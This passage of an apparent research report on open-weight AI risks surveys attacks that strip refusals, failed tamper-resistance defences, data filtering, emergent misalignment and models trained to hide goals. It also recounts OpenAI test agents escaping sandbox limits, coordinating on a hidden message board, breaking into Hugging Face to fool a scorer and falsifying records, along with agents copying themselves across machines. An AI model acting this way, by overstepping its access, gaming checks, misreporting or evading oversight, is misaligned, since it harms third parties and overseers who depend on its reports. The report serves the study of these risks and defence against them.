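These results are more worrying than a simple count of refusals would be, because the limit on lost ability meant that the attacked models were still nearly as capable as before. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, one attack made a model from Alibaba highly compliant but cut its score on the ability test from 59% to 18%, so it would answer dangerous questions badly.

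The researchers also applied seven published defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two defences cut the Llama models' scores on the ability test from around 40% to below 10%, and the attacks still got harmful answers out of them. TAR did somewhat better than most, lowering the worst result for the ready-made Llama version by 0.12, but that version had lost more than half its score on the ability test before any attack.

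The defences were more useful against weak attacks. When only 2% of the fine-tuning data was harmful and the training was short, a carefully adjusted defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. This might help a company whose fine-tuning data contains a few bad examples, but someone trying to remove the model's refusals can use a stronger attack.

Kuo and colleagues then showed that an attacker may not need to train the model. They tried two simple methods on models protected by TAR and SEAM: abliteration, and writing the opening words of a compliant answer so that the model continues from there. Before the attacks, the protected models gave harmful answers to fewer than 10% of requests in most tests. The attacks raised this to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the defence and the test. The results for abliteration on a Llama model with 8 billion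 weights show both how the defences failed and the drawbacks of resisting the attack.

| Version of the model | Harmful answers before abliteration | Harmful answers after abliteration | General-knowledge score before abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 13% | 85% | 68% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 63% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% | 47% |

These figures somewhat favor the attacker, because the researchers tried 96 variations of the edit and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. But ten well-chosen variations still achieved, on average, 85% of the full success rate. TAR was the most resistant, but it lowered general knowledge scores by about 20 points, and on another test abliteration got harmful answers from it 62% of the time.

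Both defences were built on the assumption that an attacker would have to teach the model something harmful. But the model already contained the harmful knowledge, so the attacker only had to stop it from refusing. As a partial remedy, Kuo and colleagues propose simulating abliteration during training, as TAR does with fine-tuning. In a small Google model, this cut abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%, though the model also began to refuse 11% of harmless requests. Adding it to TAR gave the best protection they found for the Llama model, but abliteration still worked on 67% of requests.

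Unlearning methods try to make a model forget dangerous material it has already learned. Most seem to hide the knowledge without removing it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples brought the knowledge back. Unrelated examples could not have restored the knowledge if the model had lost it.

Casper and colleagues compared inventors' results for their own defences with outside researchers' results. Inventors often report that their defences survive training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last for several hundred steps. Better methods may still appear, since nobody has yet tried running this kind of defensive training throughout pre-training or against a wide mix of attacks. But there may be a limit to how thoroughly later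 training can suppress what a model learned earlier.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Filtering the training data avoids this problem because the model never learns the material. The best evidence comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a specialist list, which removed about 8% of the pre-training documents. A milder version used a small AI classifier to select which of some flagged documents to keep. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

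The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on general tests but much worse on questions about dangerous biology. To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text the filter had removed. After 10,000 steps, the models still did worse on those questions than an unfiltered model. Defences added after training had failed at least ten times sooner. Harmless fine-tuning quickly undid the best of those defences, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

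The result is strong, but only for small models and one subject. The tests used multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge related to biological weapons, so they didn't measure whether a model could help someone build one. Larger models learn more from each example and might need stricter filtering. An attacker with enough data and computing power could also presumably train the model further and teach it the knowledge that filtering had left out.

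Filtering also fails when the missing information is easy to look up. When researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, the model could use it. Circuit breaking, a defence added after training, helped by disrupting the model's internal processing of dangerous topics. But no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues observe that a person who can find such text hardly needs the model to repeat it. This is less reassuring for an autonomous agent, which could run the search and act on the results with no person involved. How well it would do this is uncertain, because human experts are better than novices at finding specialist answers online, and Casper and colleagues knew of no test of whether the same is true of large models.

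OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. It had filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data and roughly halved several biology-related data sets. To see whether the halving had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same cut. After removing the refusals from both, they found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict, so the reduction had made no visible difference.

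The two findings may be compatible. O'Brien's team removed nearly everything their filter flagged, while OpenAI tested the effect of halving the amount of biology data. A model trained on half of a very large body of text about a subject may still learn most of what the full text contains. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI did not publish enough detail to check it. Casper and colleagues similarly conclude that filtering can work but may depend heavily on how a developer does it.

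They also find that how well filtering works depends on what a developer is trying to remove. It seems to work best on whole fields of science or engineering. It has done little to instil simple habits such as refusing harmful requests, and it has failed on some narrow scientific topics. They leave open whether it can remove offensive hacking skills, many of which are also used to defend computer systems.

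Moonshot tried that with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026 and planned to publish as open weights by 4 November. The earlier Kimi K3 had already completed an average of 17 steps in a simulated attack on a computer network, compared with 11 for the previous best open model and 28.5 for the leading American ones, TechInformed reported. When Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro, it said it aimed not to release weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express.

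According to The News' *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company found hacking material in the data for both mid-training, which comes after most of pre-training and uses more selective data, and reinforcement learning. It removed this material and kept the general programming content. The filtered model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the restrictions.

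The filter therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still succeeded about four times out of five. It also did better than its predecessor, so its release would still increase the hacking ability that anyone could download. According to ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026), Moonshot acknowledged that K3.1 Pro could still find security flaws but maintained that other advanced models were better at it. The published scores also cover only the model as Moonshot trained it. Someone could train a copy on hacking tasks again, and the scores don't show how much effort it would take to recover the missing 9.5 points.

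### Keeping risky knowledge separable

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers and security teams. Modular training is an attempt to avoid this. In ordinary training, what a model learns from a text can end up anywhere in the network. In modular training, the developer directs what the model learns from dangerous texts into a specific group of weights. The developer can then delete that group from the public version and keep the full model for vetted laboratories, without paying to train two models.

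The method depends on the knowledge staying in the module where the developer put it. If some of it leaks into the other weights, or if the model can infer it from related material, deleting the module removes less than it appears to. The method also would not protect against a thief who stole the version that still contains the module.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement for hosted models. The developer trains a model on filtered data and lets trusted users connect it to a separate database of sensitive material, which a thief who took only the weights would not get. Developers could also give users most of a model's layers and keep the rest on their own servers, so that nobody else could run the full model. Casper and colleagues note that splitting a model this way slows it down, and that attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part when it is small. Both protections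 last only as long as the developer keeps control of the database or the missing layers, and a model that depends on its developer's servers is not really open-weight.

### The abilities developers can't leave out

Filtering and modular training both rely on most customers not needing the dangerous knowledge. This is largely true of biological weapons. A company that uses a model to write software or prepare accounts won't notice if the model knows little about dangerous viruses.

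The abilities that an autonomous system needs are also the main ones that developers sell. To operate for long without a person, a modified model has to break a goal into steps, write and repair programs, use tools and recover from its mistakes. Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro but kept its general programming skills. According to ABC Color, the company designed the model for programming and financial research, among other uses. A model that can write and debug complex programs already has much of what it needs to attack them, which may partly explain why the filtered version still scored 81%.

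The failures of the altered gpt-oss in hacking tests in 2025 support the same conclusion. They came mostly from poor time management, clumsy tool use and giving up too early. Ordinary customers complain about the same faults, so developers have a commercial reason to fix them, and anyone who later removes the refusals from an improved open-weight model gets the improvements too.

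## Giving a model different goals

A model that has lost its refusals still has no aim of its own. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested a version of GPT-4o that the company had never trained to refuse. They asked it 44 questions that might draw out hostile answers, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It scored 7% on their measure of malicious, illegal or unethical answers. The bad answers came from a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and the model showed no general hostility.

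An operator who wants an agent that persists and gathers resources has to give it a goal, either by writing one into its instructions or by training one into the weights. But an operator may also get such an agent unintentionally, by setting a difficult task and leaving the agent to find the means. In July 2026, a task of this kind led OpenAI's agents to break into another company.

### Writing the goal into the instructions

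The best-known early attempt was ChaosGPT. In April 2023 an anonymous user connected an OpenAI model to Auto-GPT, a free program that ran the model in a loop, and gave it goals that included destroying humanity and gaining power. The agent looked up nuclear weapons on the web and posted threats on Twitter, but the model was far too weak to make progress towards its goals.

By 2026 criminals were giving agents more modest goals and much better tools. That summer the security firm Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and the operators of an attack agent sent it their full instructions, expecting a real model to carry them out. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, the agent's job was to find vulnerable systems, break in, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency.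 It had about 74 tools and could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. It ran on other people's AI models, so the victims paid for the computing power and the operators avoided provider bans.

This agent would count as power-seeking, since it was meant to take money, access and computing power from people without their authorisation. But the operators chose those aims and would have received the proceeds. Symantec's decoy recorded the instructions without running them, so we know what the operators wanted but not how well the agent worked. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs, a security research group, caught three other operators using exposed AI servers to run hacking tools, two of which were autonomous.

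Leading models can follow an instruction to seek power. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven of them in charge of a simulated computer system and used other AI models to check the records for signs of power-seeking. When the researchers explicitly told the models to seek power, the checks found it every time. They ran this version to check that their test worked, but the result also suggests that an operator can get this behaviour without specially training a model.

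A goal given only in a model's instructions affects the model only while those instructions are in its input, and anyone who can edit them can change the goal. Someone who has the weights can make the goal more durable by training the model to pursue it.

### Training in a goal and hiding it

Researchers have trained models to have hidden aims to test whether auditors can find them. The largest collection of such models, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), contains 56 models, each with one of 14 worrying behaviours, including excessive deference, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a particular country. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked directly.

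The two main methods of instilling the behaviours were to train a model on invented documents and to train it on examples of the behaviour itself. An AI investigator had more trouble exposing the models trained on examples, and more thorough training against confessing made models even harder to expose. The investigator's most effective tools used other models to write a wide variety of questions for the suspect model.

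These results make it plausible that someone could publish an open-weight model altered to have a loyalty its users would not notice. They are weaker evidence that a trainer can make a model pursue a long-term plan, because a model can favour one country in its answers without being able or inclined to spend weeks gaining power for that country.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior far beyond the subject of the training data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when people asked it about subjects unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

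Betley and colleagues also trained a model on nearly identical flawed code presented as material for a security course, and most of the effect disappeared. This suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. The model trained on flawed code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to the model's general behavior.

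Wang and colleagues found the same effect after training models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked a model trained on incorrect car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtle errors in the training data had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones. The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers, and in that case it was substantially stronger in a model that had never had safety training. An attacker might therefore get a more hostile model by removing its refusals before training it this way.

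Later researchers reproduced the effect in open-weight models, but at very different rates. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the highest rate cited here.

| Model | Narrow training data | Test questions | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Flawed code | 8 selected questions | 20% |
| GPT-4o | Flawed code | 48 questions fixed in advance | 6% |
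| Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights | Flawed code | The same 8 questions | 1.8% to 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights | Flawed code presented as teaching material | The same 8 questions | 4.5% to 8.0% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | Risky financial advice | A separate set | 40.7%, up from 0% |

The studies used different judges and different questions, so the table can't show whether larger models are more susceptible. Nadaf's two results for Qwen fit poorly with the original explanation, because the teaching version did at least as much harm as the other. But a finer measurement, of how the first step of training shifted the model's preference between good and bad answers, showed a small difference in the expected direction. Apparent intention therefore had at most a weak influence on this model.

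#### Where the hostility comes from

The leading explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from human writing during pre-training, and narrow fine-tuning strengthens an unpleasant one. To look for such characters, Wang and colleagues used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into about 2.1 million patterns. They compared the patterns before and after fine-tuning and found ten that strongly influenced misalignment. The most important, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models improved their behaviour.

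Nadaf ran a similar test on Qwen before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model process the same answers twice, once with instructions describing the speaker as reckless and once as careful. The difference in the model's internal activity showed how it represented the speaker's character, and the difference was similar across four unrelated subjects. He then fine-tuned the model while blocking that part of its activity, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking a random part of the same size made no difference. When he added the reckless pattern to the model without fine-tuning it, it gave misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

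This is good evidence that the structure exists before the harmful training and carries its effects. But the blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the fall to zero may overstate how separable the two are. Nadaf also tested only one model.

The patterns seem to come partly from fiction and other writing about villains. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that activated these patterns and repeatedly found stories of villainous characters and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from their content did. Apparently, a model can be trained on stories about villains without imitating them, and is more likely to change when the training data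 puts it in the villain's role.

Some researchers doubt that the effect is as mysterious as its name implies. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that most explanations depend on subjective choices about how to manipulate a model's internal activity. It also cites work suggesting that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that answers to some questions are damaged more than others, and that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning helps predict how badly it will answer afterwards.

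#### How far this is from seeking power

Emergent misalignment makes it easier to produce a hostile model by accident, but it gives the trainer little choice of goal. The model tends to imitate a stock villain, and does so only some of the time. Anyone who holds the weights can also easily reverse the misalignment. Wang and colleagues used 200 good examples to eliminate the misalignment caused by flawed code, although Nadaf found that three ways of editing the weights directly did not remove it.

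Almost all of these experiments measured what a model wrote in reply to questions, not what it did when it could act. Wang and colleagues also did not count a wish for more power as misaligned unless the answer was malicious or promoted something illegal or unethical, so their scores are a poor measure of power-seeking. Their most relevant result came from training a model to cheat on real programming tasks. The model did not become broadly hostile, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Those behaviors would be more useful than praising dictators to an agent trying to avoid being stopped.

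### Why an ordinary goal might be enough

Even an agent with a harmless goal might seek power as a means to achieve it. This idea is known as instrumental convergence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of research on scheming AI, summarises it as the claim that a model can best achieve any objective by gathering power and resources. Money and computing power help with almost any task, and an agent can't finish its work if someone switches it off.

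Alexander Turner and colleagues developed a mathematical version of the argument in 2021. In a simplified example, an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which lets it choose among three others. Suppose we know nothing about its goal, so each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most. The chance that it must keep running to reach that outcome is 3/4. With n outcomes available to a running agent, the chance is n/(n + 1), which approaches 1 as n grows. For most goals, staying on is therefore the better choice, because it keeps more options open.

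The example assumes that the agent's goal is drawn at random and that the agent chooses the best action for that goal. But developers don't pick goals at random. They train models to stop when asked, and if that training works, the model's values include shutting down on request. Real models also often fail to find the best action. Nor does the example show how much power an agent would seek, and keeping a program running for another hour requires far less than taking over a data centre.

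The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the informal argument and the theorems for instrumental convergence, and concludes that neither establishes a version strong enough to show that power-seeking AI threatens humanity's existence. That criticism of the existential claim is fair, but an operator's agent could do serious damage even if only a much weaker version is true, in which agents sometimes take access and resources they were never given because these help with the task.

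Azarm and colleagues tested something close to the weaker version. They gave models routine maintenance jobs that didn't require extra power and checked whether the models took it anyway. If the job was to create an account that could only read certain files, for example, a model failed if it also gave itself unrestricted administrator rights. In some versions of the experiment, the researchers warned each model that they would shut it down if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests.

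Across 2,800 tasks, power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5% depending on the model, after correction for false alarms by the AI judges. The models more often cheated on the tests or resisted changes to their goals. These rates are low, but the tasks were short, with at most 25 rounds each, and the models could complete them by permitted means. We can't tell from these results what an agent would do if it had days to work on a task it couldn't complete that way.

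### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were in that position in July 2026. The company was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. For each task, an agent had to use a specific flaw in a program to obtain a piece of hidden text. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw couldn't be used in the required way. There were 198 tasks that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests.

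Investigators attributed about 95% of the activity in the break-in to an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. They attributed about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that both models had "reduced cyber refusals" for the test. Nobody had trained either model to be hostile or told it to attack another company.

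Starting on 8 July, agents escaped the restrictions on internet access and found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal server. They then used unknown software flaws and login details found online to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers, took passwords and keys for other systems, and downloaded four private collections of code. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. The Decoder reported that they took roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

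Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack that an autonomous AI system carried out from start to finish. The company had already reported the attack to the authorities but didn't yet know whose system it was. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test on 20 July.

#### What the agents were trying to do

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three outside researchers, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning, along with the messages the agents had exchanged. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could deceive it. OpenAI had first said that the agents wanted the answers to the test. Many agents had already worked out that their tasks were impossible. They had also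 found a way to calculate the hidden text, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. The agents attacked a company to get around such a check, but OpenAI had never switched one on, so the calculated text would have passed.

The revised account of the motive is more convincing than the original because it rests on what the agents wrote while they worked. However, the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. They found that it made mistakes, and they could not rule out that it had misled them about agents like itself.

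On either account, the break-in fits the weaker form of instrumental convergence well. The agents collected passwords, internet access and administrator rights because these might help them get a test score, even though a test score has no obvious connection with another company's passwords. Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026) noted that safety researchers had warned for decades about AI seeking new capabilities to fulfil its goals.

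Task difficulty seems to explain much of the difference from Azarm's results. Only 22% of the ExploitGym tasks had never been solved, but they made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages. Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to join in. An agent that can do its job by ordinary means has little reason to break into anything, but one that is stuck and has days to work may keep trying until it finds a way around the rules.

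Much smaller tasks can produce the same pattern. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* described an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class. The assistant found that the booking system let one customer cancel another's place, and removed a stranger from the class.

#### A learned habit or a general tendency

Training had rewarded the agents for taking access, so they may not have worked out for themselves that access is useful for almost any goal. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and earned the reward. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this kind of behaviour had become more common as training went on.

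Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that dangerous goals were always likely to arise this way. On this view, a model trained only to predict text mostly imitates people, but training it to complete tasks gives it goals based on success, including a general drive to gain abilities that make success more likely. The break-in supports the claim that task training produces goals based on success. It is weaker evidence for a general drive to gain abilities, because a habit of probing for access whenever a tool fails would have produced much the same behaviour.

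The distinction matters for prevention because a developer can stop rewarding a bad habit, but would struggle more with a tendency that follows from having goals at all. OpenAI's later experiments suggest that the behaviour is quite sensitive to circumstances. When OpenAI ran the test with the software it uses in its products and their instructions to stay within bounds, the rate at which models attacked outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100. This is encouraging for OpenAI's customers, but it doesn't help against someone who runs stolen or published weights, because that person writes the instructions.

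#### Agents that gave up their own chances

Wijk and colleagues found a number of examples of self-sacrifice in the messages. The simplest version of the argument predicts that agents always protect their own operation, which would make such examples rare. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help others cheat. A few crashed or ended their own runs this way. Others were more cautious. The agent that had proposed one type of risky experiment removed its own version minutes before finishing, because it judged the risk to its result too great.

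About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined anyway because they expected it to help their peers.

An agent that treats copies of itself as interchangeable could be harder to stop than one that tries to save itself, because shutting down a single copy achieves little if the others keep its notes. OpenAI wiped an earlier message board on 6 July without realising it existed, and agents had started a new one by 8 July.

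Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (Mother Jones, *We're now relying on AI to police AI*, 2026). That is an expert's impression of something nobody can measure. The agents had impressive skills and cooperated on a large scale, but OpenAI supplied their computing power, so they never had to find or pay for it. Much of the activity stopped when a large batch of runs ended on 12 July.

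### How long a goal lasts

A modified model can become a lasting threat only if it keeps pursuing its goal over weeks of work and many thousands of steps. The evidence on whether models can do this is mixed, though agents have become better at it.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents told to maximise a hedge fund's profits in a simulated stock market. Recent agents kept to this goal even under pressure to abandon it. But when the researchers gave them a history in which a weaker agent had strayed from the goal, they often continued to stray. Similarly, OpenAI listed messages from other agents among the causes of its models' departure from their assigned goal during the Hugging Face break-in. Groups of agents can work for longer than a single agent, but they can also pass on their mistakes.

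Models can also break down during very long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes a test in which models manage a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens of text. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" and rarely recovered. The meltdowns were not clearly connected to the model running out of space for its history, so a larger memory may not prevent them. Software that condenses an agent's history to save space can also silently drop material and let the goal drift.

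Drift is hard for an operator to spot. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that it builds up from actions that each look reasonable. An operator who checks only the final result may not find the problem until the agent has wasted a lot of effort, so the researchers trained a second agent to watch the first and correct it as it works. A criminal group could do the same, but it would have to run two agents.

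A goal trained into the weights remains even if the instructions are lost, but the disposition may still be too inconsistent to guide a long operation. If each answer were independent of the last, the Llama model that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time would give ten in a row only about once in 8,000 attempts. In practice the answers would not be independent, because a model tends to continue in the manner of what it has already written. This could make its behaviour much more consistent, whether aligned or misaligned. None of these studies tested whether such a model would pursue one hostile aim through a long task.

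The Hugging Face agents were more coherent than any of these experiments would suggest. Hundreds of them spent days trying to deceive the scorer, dividing the work and returning to it after setbacks. Their goal came from training to succeed at tasks, and developers strengthen that training in every new model. An attacker is likely to get more persistence from that training than from making a model imitate a villain.

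### Whether an attacker would want an agent that might not obey

Most attackers would not deliberately give a model goals that conflict with their own. The operators in the Symantec case wanted cryptocurrency, and an agent that kept the money or ignored an order to stop would be useless to them. A broadly misaligned model would also be a poor tool, because it became hostile through training to give people bad code or bad advice, and the operator would be one of the people it advised.

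Persistent agents can also deceive their own operators. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents whose records they examined showed a clear interest in falsifying those records, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. The falsification was aimed at an automatic scorer, but a criminal who funds an agent and judges it by its reports is in much the same position.

Autonomy is attractive because it saves labour. If a person took ten seconds to approve each of the 100,000 steps allowed in the Symantec case, the job would take nearly 280 hours, or about seven weeks of full-time work. An operator who wants to attack thousands of targets therefore has to give up most of that supervision. OpenAI researcher Michael Dalton told a security conference to expect attackers to deliberately use groups of agents like those in the Hugging Face break-in. The attackers would presumably try to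 keep control of their agents, but with fewer staff and less monitoring than OpenAI had when it lost track of its own.

An agent that escapes its operator's control is thus more likely to come from an attacker who delegates too much than from one who builds such an agent on purpose. The few people who do want an AI that no one controls could put that goal in the instructions of an open-weight model today, as ChaosGPT's creator did with a much weaker model. The agent would still stop running if its computer shut down, unless it could install a working copy of itself on another computer.

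## Whether a modified model can sustain and copy itself

In laboratory tests, AI agents can now break into a weakly defended computer, install a working copy of a model there and start that copy on the next computer. Some did this with open-weight models small enough to run on a single graphics processor. But the researchers chose the computers, left them easy to enter and told the agents to spread. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find suitable machines for itself or pay for them, and keep access to them.

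### What self-sufficiency requires

In November 2024, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described a scenario called rogue replication, in which an agent obtains a model's weights, acquires money or computers, copies itself, and evades attempts to shut it down. If an operator has downloaded or stolen a model, the agent has the weights from the start. It then mainly needs computers, which it can rent if it has money, or break into.

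Anthropic and OpenAI both used to track a model's ability to sustain and copy itself as one that called for safeguards. As Air, Volkov and colleagues recount in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Anthropic demoted it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release. Models have meanwhile become much better at it.

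In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that covers obtaining resources, taking weights out of a protected system, installing them elsewhere and staying there for long periods. They concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many of the steps involved. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that models were good at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating the websites of companies that rent it out, but struggled to install copies and keep their access.

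The institute also cautioned that a model that passed every separate task might still fail at the whole sequence. One reason is that errors compound. A model that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time will complete all ten only about 35% of the time, unless it can notice and repair its mistakes.

### Installing a copy on another computer

In some early tests of this kind, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each asked models to write a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another without human help. The worm would send requests to a hosted model as it spread, so the host could have disabled it by refusing them. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in China instead studied agents that ran on local models and copied those models to another machine. They found that 11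 of 32 AI systems could do this. One model with 32 billion weights succeeded in 70% of attempts. But the researchers had already given the agents access to the target machine, so this was closer to a test of installing software than of escaping.

In tests by Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade, the agent also had to break into its target. Each target was a simple web application with one planted security flaw. The researchers gave the agent a single set of instructions to get in and install a model there, then left it alone. They counted an attempt as a success if the new copy answered requests.

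| Model | Took full control of the target | Left a working copy | Left a working copy, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion weights | 64% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion weights | 58% | 33% | 27% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also reached 33% when it complied, up from 0% for GPT-5 the year before. But it refused more than half the time, so it left a working copy in only 15% of all attempts.

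The rise from 6% to 81% came almost entirely from models getting better at moving a very large file, installing the software that runs it and fixing whatever went wrong. News reports often presented the rise as progress in hacking, but Claude Opus 4 took control of the target in all 36 of its attempts. It copied the weights in only eight and got them running properly in two. Developers are already improving models' file-transfer, installation and troubleshooting skills for paying customers.

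The Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not reach their own weights, which stayed on their developers' computers, so they installed a Qwen model instead. Their scores therefore measure how well a strong agent can set up an open-weight model on someone else's machine, and suggest what open-weight models may do once they are as capable.

The smaller Qwen model ran on one data-centre graphics processor. Its 33% success rate comes from only 48 attempts, so the true rate on this target could plausibly be between about 22% and 47%. Even 22% would be a large increase from the previous generation, in which a Qwen model with 35 billion weights never produced a working copy in 25 attempts.

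Refusals were the main obstacle for the larger Qwen model, which refused in 77 of 124 attempts. Air and colleagues found that describing the task differently often avoided refusals. An operator who had removed the refusals from the weights would not need to reword the task, and could expect a success rate closer to 19% than 7%, provided the removal did no other damage. A determined operator could probably do better, because the researchers did no fine-tuning for the task and used general-purpose agent software.

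### From one copy to many

A copy matters much more if it can make further copies. Air and colleagues tested this by starting the larger Qwen model from machines that earlier agents had set up, and giving it new targets with different flaws. It left a working copy on the second target in 9% of the attempts it didn't refuse, and on the third in 6%.

The researchers also ran the smaller Qwen model on rented computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started one agent with one set of instructions, and in 2 hours and 41 minutes the model had copied itself to each of the other three machines in turn, without human help. This shows that such a chain is possible, but not that it is reliable. If each hop succeeds a third of the time, three in a row will succeed about once in 27 attempts.

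Whether a population of copies grows or dies out depends on how many new copies each one makes before somebody removes it. Suppose that a copy can try n suitable computers in that time and succeeds with a fraction s of them. The average number of new copies is then

R = n × s

and the population grows only if R is greater than 1. At a success rate of 33%, each copy would need to find four suitable computers. At 6% it would need about 17. In the experiments, the researchers supplied the targets, so the value of n on the real internet is unknown.

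Palisade also published a simulator that assumes an unlimited supply of targets. With the success rate and speed of Claude Opus 4.6, it produced 13,000 simulated copies in twelve hours, or one doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper limit, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*.

A worm on a fixed network better shows what happens when targets are limited. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), a team led from the University of Toronto, built a worm around an open-weight model that runs on a single graphics processor. They released it on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux and Windows computers and household-type devices, which they had set up with weaknesses common on real corporate networks. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each time.

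On average, Guan's worm gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. The longest line of descent reached seven generations. A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks and stops spreading once people patch the flaws it relies on, but this one worked out an attack for each machine it targeted. It also read published warnings and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended.

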